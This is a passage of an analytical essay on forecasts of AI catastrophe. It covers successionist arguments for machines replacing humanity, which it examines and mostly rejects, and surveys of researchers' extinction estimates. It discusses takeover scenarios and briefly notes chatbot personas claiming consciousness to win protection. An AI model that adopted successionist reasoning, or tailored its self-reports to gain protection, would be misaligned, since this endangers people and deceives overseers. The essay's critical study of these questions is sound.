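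The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. Emma Hoes, one of the two political scientists who ran the study, said in a University of Zurich release that attention to long-term risks doesn't automatically reduce attention to present ones.

The study was large enough to be informative. If each experiment had 3,600 participants in three equal groups, it would probably have detected a shift in worry of about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small for a survey. If the researchers were biased, it was probably against the result they found. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post by a writer who takes the risk of extinction seriously, complains that Hoes dismissed that risk as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the findings.

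But money and legislators' time are limited in a way that worry isn't. A person can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, while a parliamentary committee with ten free days has to divide them between the two. Reading a few headlines is also different from following years of news coverage. The experiments are strong evidence that the public can fear more than one thing at a time, but much weaker evidence about how governments and newspapers set their priorities.

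### The duty to warn

Someone who has good evidence of a serious danger and could help others avoid it ought to warn them. For AI, this duty seems overwhelming because so many lives are at stake. If publishing a warning reduces the chance of 8 billion deaths by one in a million, it saves an expected 8,000 lives, which is more than enough to outweigh some needless anxiety.

The same arithmetic applies if the warning does harm. If it feeds a race to build AI and raises the chance that everyone dies by two in a million, the expected toll is 16,000 deaths. Multiplying by 8 billion makes the effect look large in either case, but doesn't show whether the warning helps or harms. A forecaster could also use this arithmetic to justify exaggeration, by claiming that a frightening lie saves thousands of lives, but people who discover the lie will trust the next warning less, even if it is true.

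So the possible size of the disaster can't settle whether to publish a particular forecast. But it gives forecasters a strong reason to word the forecast so that it is more likely to help than to harm, which mostly means including what Darwin and Ehrlich left out.

### What a responsible forecast states

In March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything to slow it. They also estimated how far measures such as isolating the sick and closing schools would reduce those numbers. Epidemiologists still argue about the model's faults, but readers could tell what the number of deaths depended on.

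| Forecast | Date | Stated probability | What would prevent the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilke on Native Americans, 1868 | Within twenty years | None, treated as certain | Nothing |
| Darwin, 1871 | "Not very distant as measured by centuries" | "Almost certainly" | Nothing mentioned |
| Ehrlich, 1968 | The 1970s | None, treated as certain | Nothing, for the famines of that decade |
| Imperial College, 2020 | The course of the epidemic | None, but a range of scenarios | Isolation, distancing and closures |

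Stating a forecast's conditions matters most, because it removes the excuse that nothing can be done. A forecaster who writes that billions will die if two governments deploy autonomous weapons without an agreement has identified a choice and who must make it. *AI 2027* does this to some extent by giving its story two endings. Forecasters should use the word "inevitable" only for disasters that would happen even if everyone tried to stop them, such as the death of the Sun.

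A single probability of extinction can leave out the most important information, which is how much our actions would change it. Suppose a researcher puts the chance at 10%. She might think it is 18% without a treaty and 2% with one, and that a treaty is as likely as not. Or she might think it is 10% whatever anyone does. A treaty would prevent most of the danger in the first case and none of it in the second. She should therefore publish both conditional probabilities, which also gives readers who feel like despairing something to work for.

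Dates let people find out who was wrong, as Dilke's twenty years did. Extinction poses a special problem, since nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast, and a forecaster who is wrong can always postpone the date. The way round this is to name something observable that should happen earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 20% chance. He thinks that if it is coming, there is a 90% chance that AI agents will be copying themselves beyond human control by 2032, and that otherwise the chance of this is 30%. If 2032 passes and it hasn't happened, his estimate should fall to

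(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 3.4%

If he still says 20%, other people are entitled to ask why.

Forecasters should also explain what would prevent the outcome, in enough detail that someone could begin. Inspections, limits on computing power and rules on who may release self-copying agents are tasks for parliaments and companies, and naming these measures directs frightened people towards institutions and away from individuals. Forecasters who know of no remedy should say so and add that others may find one. Ehrlich, for example, was sure that India couldn't feed itself while Indian farmers were already planting the new wheat.

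Readers may still miss a forecast's conditions. Newspapers put Imperial's figures of 510,000 and 2.2 million deaths in their headlines, often without the condition attached. After governments imposed lockdowns and fewer people died, critics called the forecast a failure. Readers are less likely to miss the condition if the forecaster puts it in the same sentence as the number.

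## Would it be wrong for machines to replace humanity?

Most people who forecast the end of humanity consider it a disaster, but some researchers who expect machines to take over would welcome it. Their view, called successionism, is that it would be acceptable or good for artificial minds to succeed humanity. Successionism has followers in the AI industry. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them.

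The best successionist arguments are about a peaceful handover to beings with better lives than ours. They are hard to refute outright, but they don't justify killing anyone. They also fit badly with the claim that competition from AI will replace humanity, because competition rewards machines for winning, whether or not they have good lives or any experiences at all.

### Machines as children

Moravec argues that we should be glad if machines take our place, just as parents should be glad when their children surpass and outlive them. He says machines will be our children because we make them and they will carry on our culture. In a passage that Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Moravec says he is less alarmed than many people because he considers future machines "ourselves in more potent form".

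Parents can hope their children will outlive them without wanting those children to throw them out of the house. Most people also have or want human children, and Moravec's machines would replace them too. As Kulveit puts it, most humans want their children to inherit the future, and successionism denies them this.

The comparison is a better argument for creating artificial offspring than for letting them replace us. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that making such beings could give our own lives more meaning, partly by securing a "collective afterlife", in which human-like lives continue after we die. The idea comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who pointed out that much of what people do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would seem pointless if they knew humanity would end soon after their own deaths. Artificial offspring could provide some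 of that continuity, and could do so just as well while living alongside human descendants.

### Does greater intelligence mean greater worth?

In 2001, de Garis wrote that the first true artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion human beings, and that failing to build it would therefore be a greater tragedy than the extinction of humanity. He admitted that this sounds monstrous "and it is, in human terms". He didn't fully act on this view. He said a true believer would keep quiet and get on with the work, but he was raising the alarm so that people could stop the artilects if they chose.

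His argument depends on the premise that worth rises in proportion to intelligence. He never defends this premise, but his figure for an artilect's worth is about the same as his figure for how much more intelligent it could be. He estimates intelligence by counting bit flips, the switches between 0 and 1 inside a computer. He puts the human brain at the equivalent of 10^16 flips a second and a computer the size of an asteroid at 10^55. By this measure, a single AI chip on sale today already exceeds a human brain, since it does about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second and flips many bits in each, yet nobody thinks the chip is worth more than a person.

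A better version of the premise is that intelligence matters because it makes richer lives possible. Most people think a person's death is worse than a mouse's, partly because the person had plans, friendships and some idea of what they were losing. Daniel Faggella, who organised the New York symposium, extends the comparison by imagining an AI as far above humans as humans are above rodents.

But we don't rank people this way. A professor's broken leg matters no more than the broken leg of a pupil who struggles to read, and a surgeon may not take a dull patient's kidneys to save a brilliant patient. One explanation is that any being able to understand and care about its own future has full moral standing, and more intelligence doesn't add to it. On that view, an artilect could be our equal but never worth a trillion of us. If standing does keep rising with intelligence, a defender of human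 equality has to explain why the differences between people are too small to count. I don't think anyone can rule out this second view by argument alone, but de Garis has to show much more than that it is possible.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought this way of comparing people with machines was dangerous. He had fled Nazi Germany in 1936 as a Jewish boy, and later wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. In *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, Pörksen reminded him that he had accused Moravec of aiming at a "final solution to the question of humanity", and asked what Moravec could have in common with the Nazis. Weizenbaum replied that Moravec was obviously no Nazi, but that he and the Nazis both degraded actual human beings and dreamed of a perfect new man. Nazi propaganda made murder easier by portraying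 Jews as vermin. Calling the brain a "meat machine", as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky did, could likewise make the end of humanity seem bearable.

The analogy is partly unfair to Moravec, because he expected taxes on robots to keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long while. A person can also believe both that the brain is a machine and that what it does is precious. Weizenbaum accepted machine metaphors as scientific tools and objected only to the claim that a person is nothing more than an information processor. His most useful remark was a warning to his own side: "One should not measure human dignity by what a machine can or cannot do." People who defend humanity by listing what computers can't do have to shorten the list whenever computers gain one of those abilities.

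### Sutton's case for letting go

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons why succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
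3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton therefore predicts that power will pass to AI, or to humans whom AI has augmented, and he accepts that this succession could turn out well or badly. He has separate reasons for welcoming it. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and he thinks building one would be a triumph. He is also open to change because he thinks the current situation is "pretty bad" and humanity's track record is far from perfect. He also sees AI as the start of a new stage of the universe, in which minds that somebody designed and understands take over from beings that merely copy themselves. (Today's AI fits that description poorly, since developers train their models and can't fully explain how they work.) In *The future of AI*, the summary of a talk, Sutton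 says that we should embrace this step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Patel questioned whether wanting change is enough. A Russian in the 1900s had good reason to want the tsar gone, but would have been wise to ask what came next. Kinship is not enough either, since the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand them the future. He suggested giving AI good values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people.

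That condition is hard to reconcile with his forecast, because succession isn't inevitable if people can refuse it. Elsewhere Sutton sounds less concerned with letting people refuse. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the history of ideas about human extinction, quotes him in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* as saying that machines may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist.

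Sutton also makes an argument that doesn't depend on inevitability. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he said in a talk that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical. He is right if such systems have interests of their own. But the abolition of slavery gave freed people a claim to equal rights and no right to take their former owners' lives. Someone who thinks a certain kind of machine would deserve freedom, but would endanger everyone if freed, has a strong reason not to build it.

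### From what wins to what is good

Several of these arguments rest on the idea that evolution has a direction and that we should help it along. De Garis called it a cosmic tragedy to "freeze evolution at the puny human level". Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the "effective accelerationism" movement, wants people to speed up the universe's evolution towards more intelligent systems, and has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

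The argument moves from the claim that more capable beings displace less capable ones to the conclusion that we ought to let them, or help. David Hume pointed out in 1740 that writers on morality go from describing what is the case to saying what ought to be, without explaining how they got there. The missing step here is a premise that whatever displaces its rivals is better than they were. That premise looks false, because rats displaced ground-nesting birds on many islands and few people think this made the islands better.

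Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, argued in his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893) that the fittest are not necessarily the best. He blamed the confusion on the word "fittest", which sounds like "best" but only means best suited to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, he said, the fittest organisms there might be lichens and microscopic algae. He also argued that we can't learn from nature which of our evolved impulses to follow: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." Huxley concluded that a society makes moral progress by combating the struggle for existence rather than imitating it.

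The same rule applies to opponents of succession. Our love of our own species presumably evolved too, but that doesn't show that it is justified.

### Shiller's argument for artificial replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller needs no cosmic destiny. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017, argues from the well-being of future generations:

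1. We will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant trait we choose, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings, such as cruelty and the decay of old age.
3. If we can make future generations much better off, and it costs us comparatively little, we should do it, even if this changes who will exist.
4. The land, energy and materials that support human lives could support much better artificial ones.
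5. So once we can do this, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller defends the third premise with the example of climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to wreck the climate for our own profit. But energy policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer in the hotter world would never have been born under a different policy. If their lives are still worth living, we haven't made any of them worse off. It must then be wrong because we chose a worse future over a better one. And if we have reason to avoid the worse future, he argues, we have a similar reason to bring about an even better one.

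In his proposal, humanity would end without force or suicide. Each generation would be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. People who wanted children could still have them. He says replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do, but not that carrying on would be wrong.

He also anticipates several replies. If struggle and imperfection make life meaningful, engineers could give artificial beings the right amount of both, and it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had the right amount. Medicine might improve humans instead, but he thinks it will be easier to start afresh, and even perfected humans would need farmland. If humans add to the world's diversity, machines could be more diverse still, and we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. With this last concession, the argument supports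 a much smaller humanity rather than extinction.

The third premise is open to doubt. Many people think a couple does nothing wrong by choosing not to have a child who would be happy, but that it would be wrong to have a child they knew would live in agony. If so, our reasons to avoid creating miserable lives are stronger than our reasons to create happy ones. Shiller answers that benefits must count for something, since nearly every policy does some harm in the far future and we would otherwise have to reject them all. But benefits could count for something and still count for less than harms. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) gives Shiller some support, since it found that people regard creating happy people as good rather than neutral. But the same participants preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average happiness, so their intuitions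 are weak evidence for either side.

The argument has a more serious problem when applied to machines that win a competition. Shiller blames human failings on evolution, which favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. Competition between machines would similarly favour traits that help them earn money or stay in operation. His explanation of human failings is therefore a reason to expect failings in the machines too, unless their designers are free enough from competition to put the machines' well-being first.

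### Can better lives make up for killing?

People could disappear in several ways, and a reason to accept one of them may be no reason to accept the others.

| How humans are replaced | What happens to people now alive | What the argument needs besides better lives for the successors |
|---|---|---|
| People freely choose to have fewer children, until none are left | They live out their lives | A claim that humanity's continuation matters less than the successors' well-being |
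| Machines or their owners take the land and food | They lose their livelihoods, and some starve | A claim that the owners owe them nothing |
| Machines or their supporters kill them | They die early | A claim that killing is acceptable if enough good comes of it |

Shiller's argument covers only the first row. Sutton's condition that change be voluntary would also exclude the other two. De Garis's comparison of worth seems to allow them, because if one artilect were really worth more than a trillion trillion trillion people, it's hard to see why killing eight billion to build it would be wrong.

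Anyone who judges outcomes only by adding up well-being faces the same problem. Suppose the resources that one person uses in a year produce 10 units of well-being, and would produce 100 if they supported machines instead. If people now alive will live another 40 years on average, waiting for them to die naturally means losing 90 × 40 = 3,600 units per person. By this arithmetic, it would be better to kill everyone immediately than to wait.

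Most moral theories reject killing people to make room for happier machines. A patient may reasonably put up with an hour at the dentist for the sake of a year without toothache, since the same person gets both. Someone killed to make room for a happier machine gets nothing in return. John Rawls made this objection to utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise total well-being, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he said that the theory treats many separate people as if they were one. A successionist can agree and add a rule against killing, but that rule has to hold even when the gains from breaking it are enormous. Shiller's wording is a little weak here. He permits only a "comparatively" small sacrifice on our part, but almost any sacrifice is comparatively small next to a utopia lasting millions of years. He needs his separate statement that nobody may use force to rule out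 killing.

Even people who judge outcomes by adding up well-being have little reason to insist on human extinction. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom compare giving all resources to digital minds with giving them 99.99% and humans 0.01%. If well-being rises in proportion to resources, the second option loses only one ten-thousandth of the value. In a very rich future, 0.01% might be enough for every human to live well.

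### Would the successors feel anything?

A machine without experiences has no well-being, however clever it is. Shiller's argument would give no reason to be glad if such machines replaced us. Bostrom has likened a world full of splendid technology, but with nobody there to enjoy it, to a Disneyland without children.

Many specialists expect that some machines will have experiences. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in fields such as AI, philosophy and forecasting. The median estimates were a 90% chance that computers could have subjective experience in principle, a 20% chance that someone will have created such a computer by 2030, and a 65% chance by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that people who find digital minds likely or important may be overrepresented. The forecasts are also only about whether any such computer will exist, which isn't enough to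 support successionism, because a few conscious machines could exist in laboratories while unconscious ones ran the economy.

Asking AI systems whether they are conscious is unlikely to help. Kulveit points out that companies often instruct their assistants to deny being conscious, while less supervised chatbot personas win more attention and protection from people if they claim to be. In each case, the answer reflects what the system gains from giving it. Shiller agrees that it's very reasonable to think we may never know whether machines are conscious, but notes that this leaves the moral question unanswered. Someone who objects to replacement only because of this uncertainty would have to reconsider if the science improved.

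Doubt about whether the machines would be conscious isn't enough to refute the arithmetic either. If there is a 50% chance that they are conscious, and conscious machines would produce ten times our well-being, replacing ourselves would still multiply expected well-being by five. But extinction is irreversible, and waiting would lose little on the timescale successionists have in mind. If the successors would flourish for a billion years, spending a thousand years finding out whether they feel anything would reduce the total by a millionth.

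### Is it speciesist to prefer humans?

According to Vox, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk objected to letting digital minds take over. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word around 1970 for prejudice against other animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. Singer argued that a being's suffering matters as much as the similar suffering of any other being, whatever their species. He thinks ignoring a pig's pain because it is a pig is the same kind of mistake as ignoring a person's pain because of their race.

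The charge of speciesism is fair against anyone who would torture a conscious machine because it is made of silicon. Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous but also thinks flat denials of AI's moral standing are unsound. Singer's principle doesn't help Page much, though, because it requires equal consideration for similar interests and so protects humans as well as machines. A machine that cleared people off their land just because they were biological would also be speciesist.

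Bernard Williams offered a bolder reply in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death in 2003. He imagined wise, kind aliens who fairly conclude that the universe would be better without us. Williams thought a human who heard their case could properly ask, "Which side are you on?" He argued that the universe has no viewpoint from which our lives matter or don't, and that there are only the viewpoints of those who live them. Vox's reporter makes much the same point by asking to whom the successors would be more valuable.

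Without limits, this reply would also justify racism, because a racist can ask which side you are on too. A comparison with families is more defensible. Parents may spend their savings on their own children rather than on more gifted strangers, but they may not rob the strangers. Similarly, people may keep the Earth for their descendants instead of giving it to cleverer beings whom nobody has built yet. This would wrong no one, since a machine that never exists can't be deprived of anything. Once conscious machines exist, people will owe them something, but it will be harder to say how much.

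### Who would have to agree?

Even a peaceful succession would end something that belongs to everyone, and no existing body has the authority to decide on it. Kulveit argues that people alive today have no right to make that choice for all future humans, and that the main ways to bring it about are force and trickery. He adds that going extinct would betray the ancestors who struggled to get us here. This argument is weaker, since our ancestors wanted many things that we rightly ignore. The interests of the living are a firmer basis for objecting. In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), nobody dies early, but people despair because no more children are born. Shiller thinks artificial descendants would prevent that despair, and for some people they might.

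Truly voluntary extinction would also be very difficult to complete, because natural selection favors people who choose to have children. Suppose 99% of people chose to have none, and the other 1%, about 80 million, had three surviving children per couple and passed on the wish for a family. Their numbers would grow by half in each generation and reach more than 10 billion after twelve generations.

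So if humanity disappeared without violence, that would be some evidence that people had lost the means to do otherwise. A commenter on the forum post *Alignment and succession* points out that gradual disempowerment could happen without violating anyone's property rights. If machines legally outbid young couples for homes, every contract would be voluntary, yet nobody would have agreed to the result. A successionist who takes consent seriously would therefore need to make sure that people have the means to refuse.

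### Why the view spreads, and how many people share it

Kulveit's essay is mostly about why successionist ideas catch on, whether or not they are true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic and build it anyway, which is uncomfortable if they want to think well of themselves. The prospect of becoming obsolete or extinct is also sad and frightening. A story in which the builders are heroes helping the universe reach its next stage relieves all this discomfort, so Kulveit expects such stories to spread, especially among people close to the work.

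This is plausible, but he illustrates it with quotations rather than measuring who believes what. Having a motive for a belief also doesn't make the belief false, and fear of obsolescence could equally lead someone to reject successionism too quickly. Kulveit's more direct criticism is that successionists defend the claim that some form of succession might someday be desirable, then act as if they had established that the succession we would get by default is good. Shiller's argument, for example, doesn't support that second claim.

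Successionists at the symposium in New York pictured the outcome differently from one another. One biologist told Vox's reporter that only a select group of people would make it through a merger with AI. A researcher from a major AI company said he would be fine with no humans surviving, because AI systems trained on human writing would preserve something of the human spirit.

The public seems unlikely to agree. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two American samples and one Chinese sample about humans going extinct in the next 100 years. In each sample, 66% to 70% said it would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. In an earlier American survey, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, 78% of 183 people called extinction bad, but they could only choose between "bad" and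 "not bad".

These questions were about extinction in general, so the answers are only indirect evidence about succession. Most of Coleman's participants imagined a catastrophe with great suffering, although on average they still thought extinction would be bad without it. One of their main reasons was the loss of all human progress, which machines might preserve. Another was a duty to protect future generations, and people may disagree about whether artificial beings would count as future generations. Torres distinguishes our species dying out from its dying out without successors. Pollsters studying succession would have to ask about each separately and tell respondents whether the successors are conscious and whether anyone had a choice.

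## How likely do researchers think this is?

No large survey of researchers covers the replacement claim itself. The closest ones cover the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human power, by any route. In the latest of these, about half of the AI researchers who replied put the chance at 10% or more. Forecasters with a good record on short-term questions have given much lower figures. There are no past cases to base an estimate on, and the answers change a lot with the wording of the question. Many informed people take the danger seriously, but their estimates are poor evidence of how large it is.

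### The estimates of 2022 and 2023

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The participants were 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. The institute counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause this by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and about 2%.

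Participants debated for months and could win money for persuasive arguments, yet the two groups' forecasts hardly moved closer together. Later accounts often report only one group's forecast. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, for instance, gives the tournament's figure as about 3% and leaves out the superforecasters.

The research project AI Impacts put a similar question to a much larger group in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the survey answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked how likely they thought it was that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and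 After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some people gave very large numbers. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

### The latest figures

The next round of the survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. The researchers had answered in December 2024, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. To the same question, they gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

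The median doubled in a year, but that exaggerates the change in opinion, since the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. Across the three versions of the question AI Impacts used, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%, the overall median would have been below 10%. The spread of answers is more informative, with a quarter of respondents giving 1% or less and a quarter giving 25% or more, according to the figures in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*.

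| Group | Date of answers | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |

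The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel of experts and questions them repeatedly to check their accuracy over time. In late spring 2026 it asked them about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. A Bloomberg article, which Insider.gr published in Greek, calls the institute's polling the best its writer knows of. The article's answer to whether AI will kill us all is "probably not", though it describes the odds as worryingly high.

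The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts, gives no probability of extinction. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, it calls the path of general-purpose AI "deeply uncertain". The report is meant to inform governments, and a single number would have hidden its contributors' disagreement.

A newer poll is much weaker evidence. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. These answers are hard to convert into probabilities, because a person can find something plausible and still think it has a 2% chance of happening.

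### What none of the surveys asked

AI Impacts' question combines extinction with disempowerment and doesn't specify a cause. A researcher who expects firms and governments to stop needing people could answer 10%, and so could one who expects a terrorist to build a virus with an AI's help. We therefore can't tell from the figures how many researchers accept the replacement claim. The question also doesn't cover displacement, because people could lose their jobs and keep their political power.

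The closest thing to a question about competition appears in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. They placed "competitive dynamics" among the five risks likely to do the most severe harm in the next five years. The term refers to companies and countries racing one another and neglecting safety, so it concerns premise 4 more than the idea that machines outcompete people. The threshold for a catastrophe was also fairly low, since a loss of more than $100 billion was enough and Hurricane Katrina caused one that large in 2005.

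The experts thought affordable precautions would help with every risk. Even with them, according to IDM, five risks would still have more than a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, including weapons, power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment. Competitive dynamics isn't one of the five, so these experts apparently don't regard the race as unstoppable, although they worry about it a great deal.

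*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* does separate the causes, but it surveyed 241 AI models. An AI race appeared in their answers far less often than the leading cause. The models were trained on human writing, which probably includes the earlier surveys, so their agreement with researchers adds little evidence.

The time frame also matters, because the replacement claim has no deadline. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a group of people worried about AI and a group of sceptics. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were roughly 40% and 30%. Much of the dispute was evidently about timing, and someone who is sceptical about this century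 may still find Moravec's long-run forecast believable.

Low estimates don't show that precautions are unnecessary, either. As a reader of Hanania pointed out, some optimists may give low estimates because they expect governments to ban or restrict the dangerous systems, in which case their forecasts would be an argument for restrictions.

### How much wording and selection matter

AI Impacts tests wording by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Those asked about automating every occupation put the date at 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close.

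The questions about extinction show a similar problem. In 2023 the median answer to the general question was 5%, but the median was 10% for a version that covered only disasters caused by humans' inability to control AI. A part can't be more probable than the whole, so some of that difference must come from the wording or from chance. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question.

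The format of the answer can matter even more. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked members of the public how likely AI is to cause human extinction. People who answered in percentages typically gave a few percent. Others saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X", and their median was below one in ten million. People unused to thinking about tiny probabilities may write 1% or 5% to mean "unlikely".

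Critics of these surveys most often point to their low response rates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm. About 15% of the people invited took part that year, and only 10% did in 2024. Researchers who saw a substantial risk, of 10% or more, made up 51% of the 2024 respondents. Even if they were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would still make up about 34% of those invited.

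AI Impacts doubts that the bias is so large. It left the topic out of the invitation, paid people to take part and compared the people who replied with those who didn't. It also cites an analysis that puts the expected response rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people at about 10%. None of this rules out a difference in opinion between people who replied and people of the same age, country and seniority who didn't. The sample also probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to compile its list.

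Selection is far stronger in some other surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a slightly altered version of the 2023 question to people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event about the danger, and their average answer before the event was 50.5%.

In another survey, more than 4,000 AI researchers said in their own words what worried them most. Only 3% named a threat to human existence, fewer than named malicious use (11%) or misinformation (9%), according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. This can be consistent with the other results, because people can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about something they see every week. The survey's response rate was 4%, so any objection to AI Impacts' results based on response rate applies here too.

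### Comparing forecasts with events

Nobody can test forecasts of human extinction the way we test weather forecasts, by checking whether it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that extinction forecasts are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can estimate a probability from the frequency of similar events, as insurers do, or derive it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Neither is possible for extinction by AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC "Nobody knows how to estimate it" while defending a figure of 10%, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

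The best available check on these forecasters is their record on questions that events have since answered. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute looked at the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated AI. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI ability, superforecasters had on average given about a 10% chance to what happened, and experts about 25%.

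This weakens the case for the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction, since some of them presumably assumed slow progress, but it doesn't show that the experts' 3% was right. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who feared AI more were not noticeably better forecasters. Those who underestimated how soon a machine would do Olympiad mathematics were wrong about premise 2, but they could still be right that clever machines won't kill everyone.

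AI forecasters also have a reputation for placing the decisive breakthrough 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls this "moving horizon" bias but warns that the evidence for it is limited. AI Impacts' surveys don't fit the pattern, because the expected wait for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024.

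### Multiplying the steps

The replacement claim needs several things to be true together. If an argument has five steps, and each has a 90% chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five do is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 59%

If each of the five steps has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 3%, so an argument can seem reasonable at every step and still be unlikely as a whole.

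The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chances that by 2070 people could build AI systems that plan and act with advanced abilities (65%); that they would have strong incentives to build them (80%); that systems which don't seek power in unintended ways would be much harder to build (40%); that some systems would seek power and do enormous damage (65%); that this would disempower nearly all humans (40%); and that their disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe (95%). The product is about 5%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

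Multiplying goes wrong when people estimate each step as if they knew nothing about the others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI becomes extremely capable, in which case each of five steps has a 90% chance, and that otherwise each has a 10% chance. Every step, looked at alone, then has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 3%. The correct figure is

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

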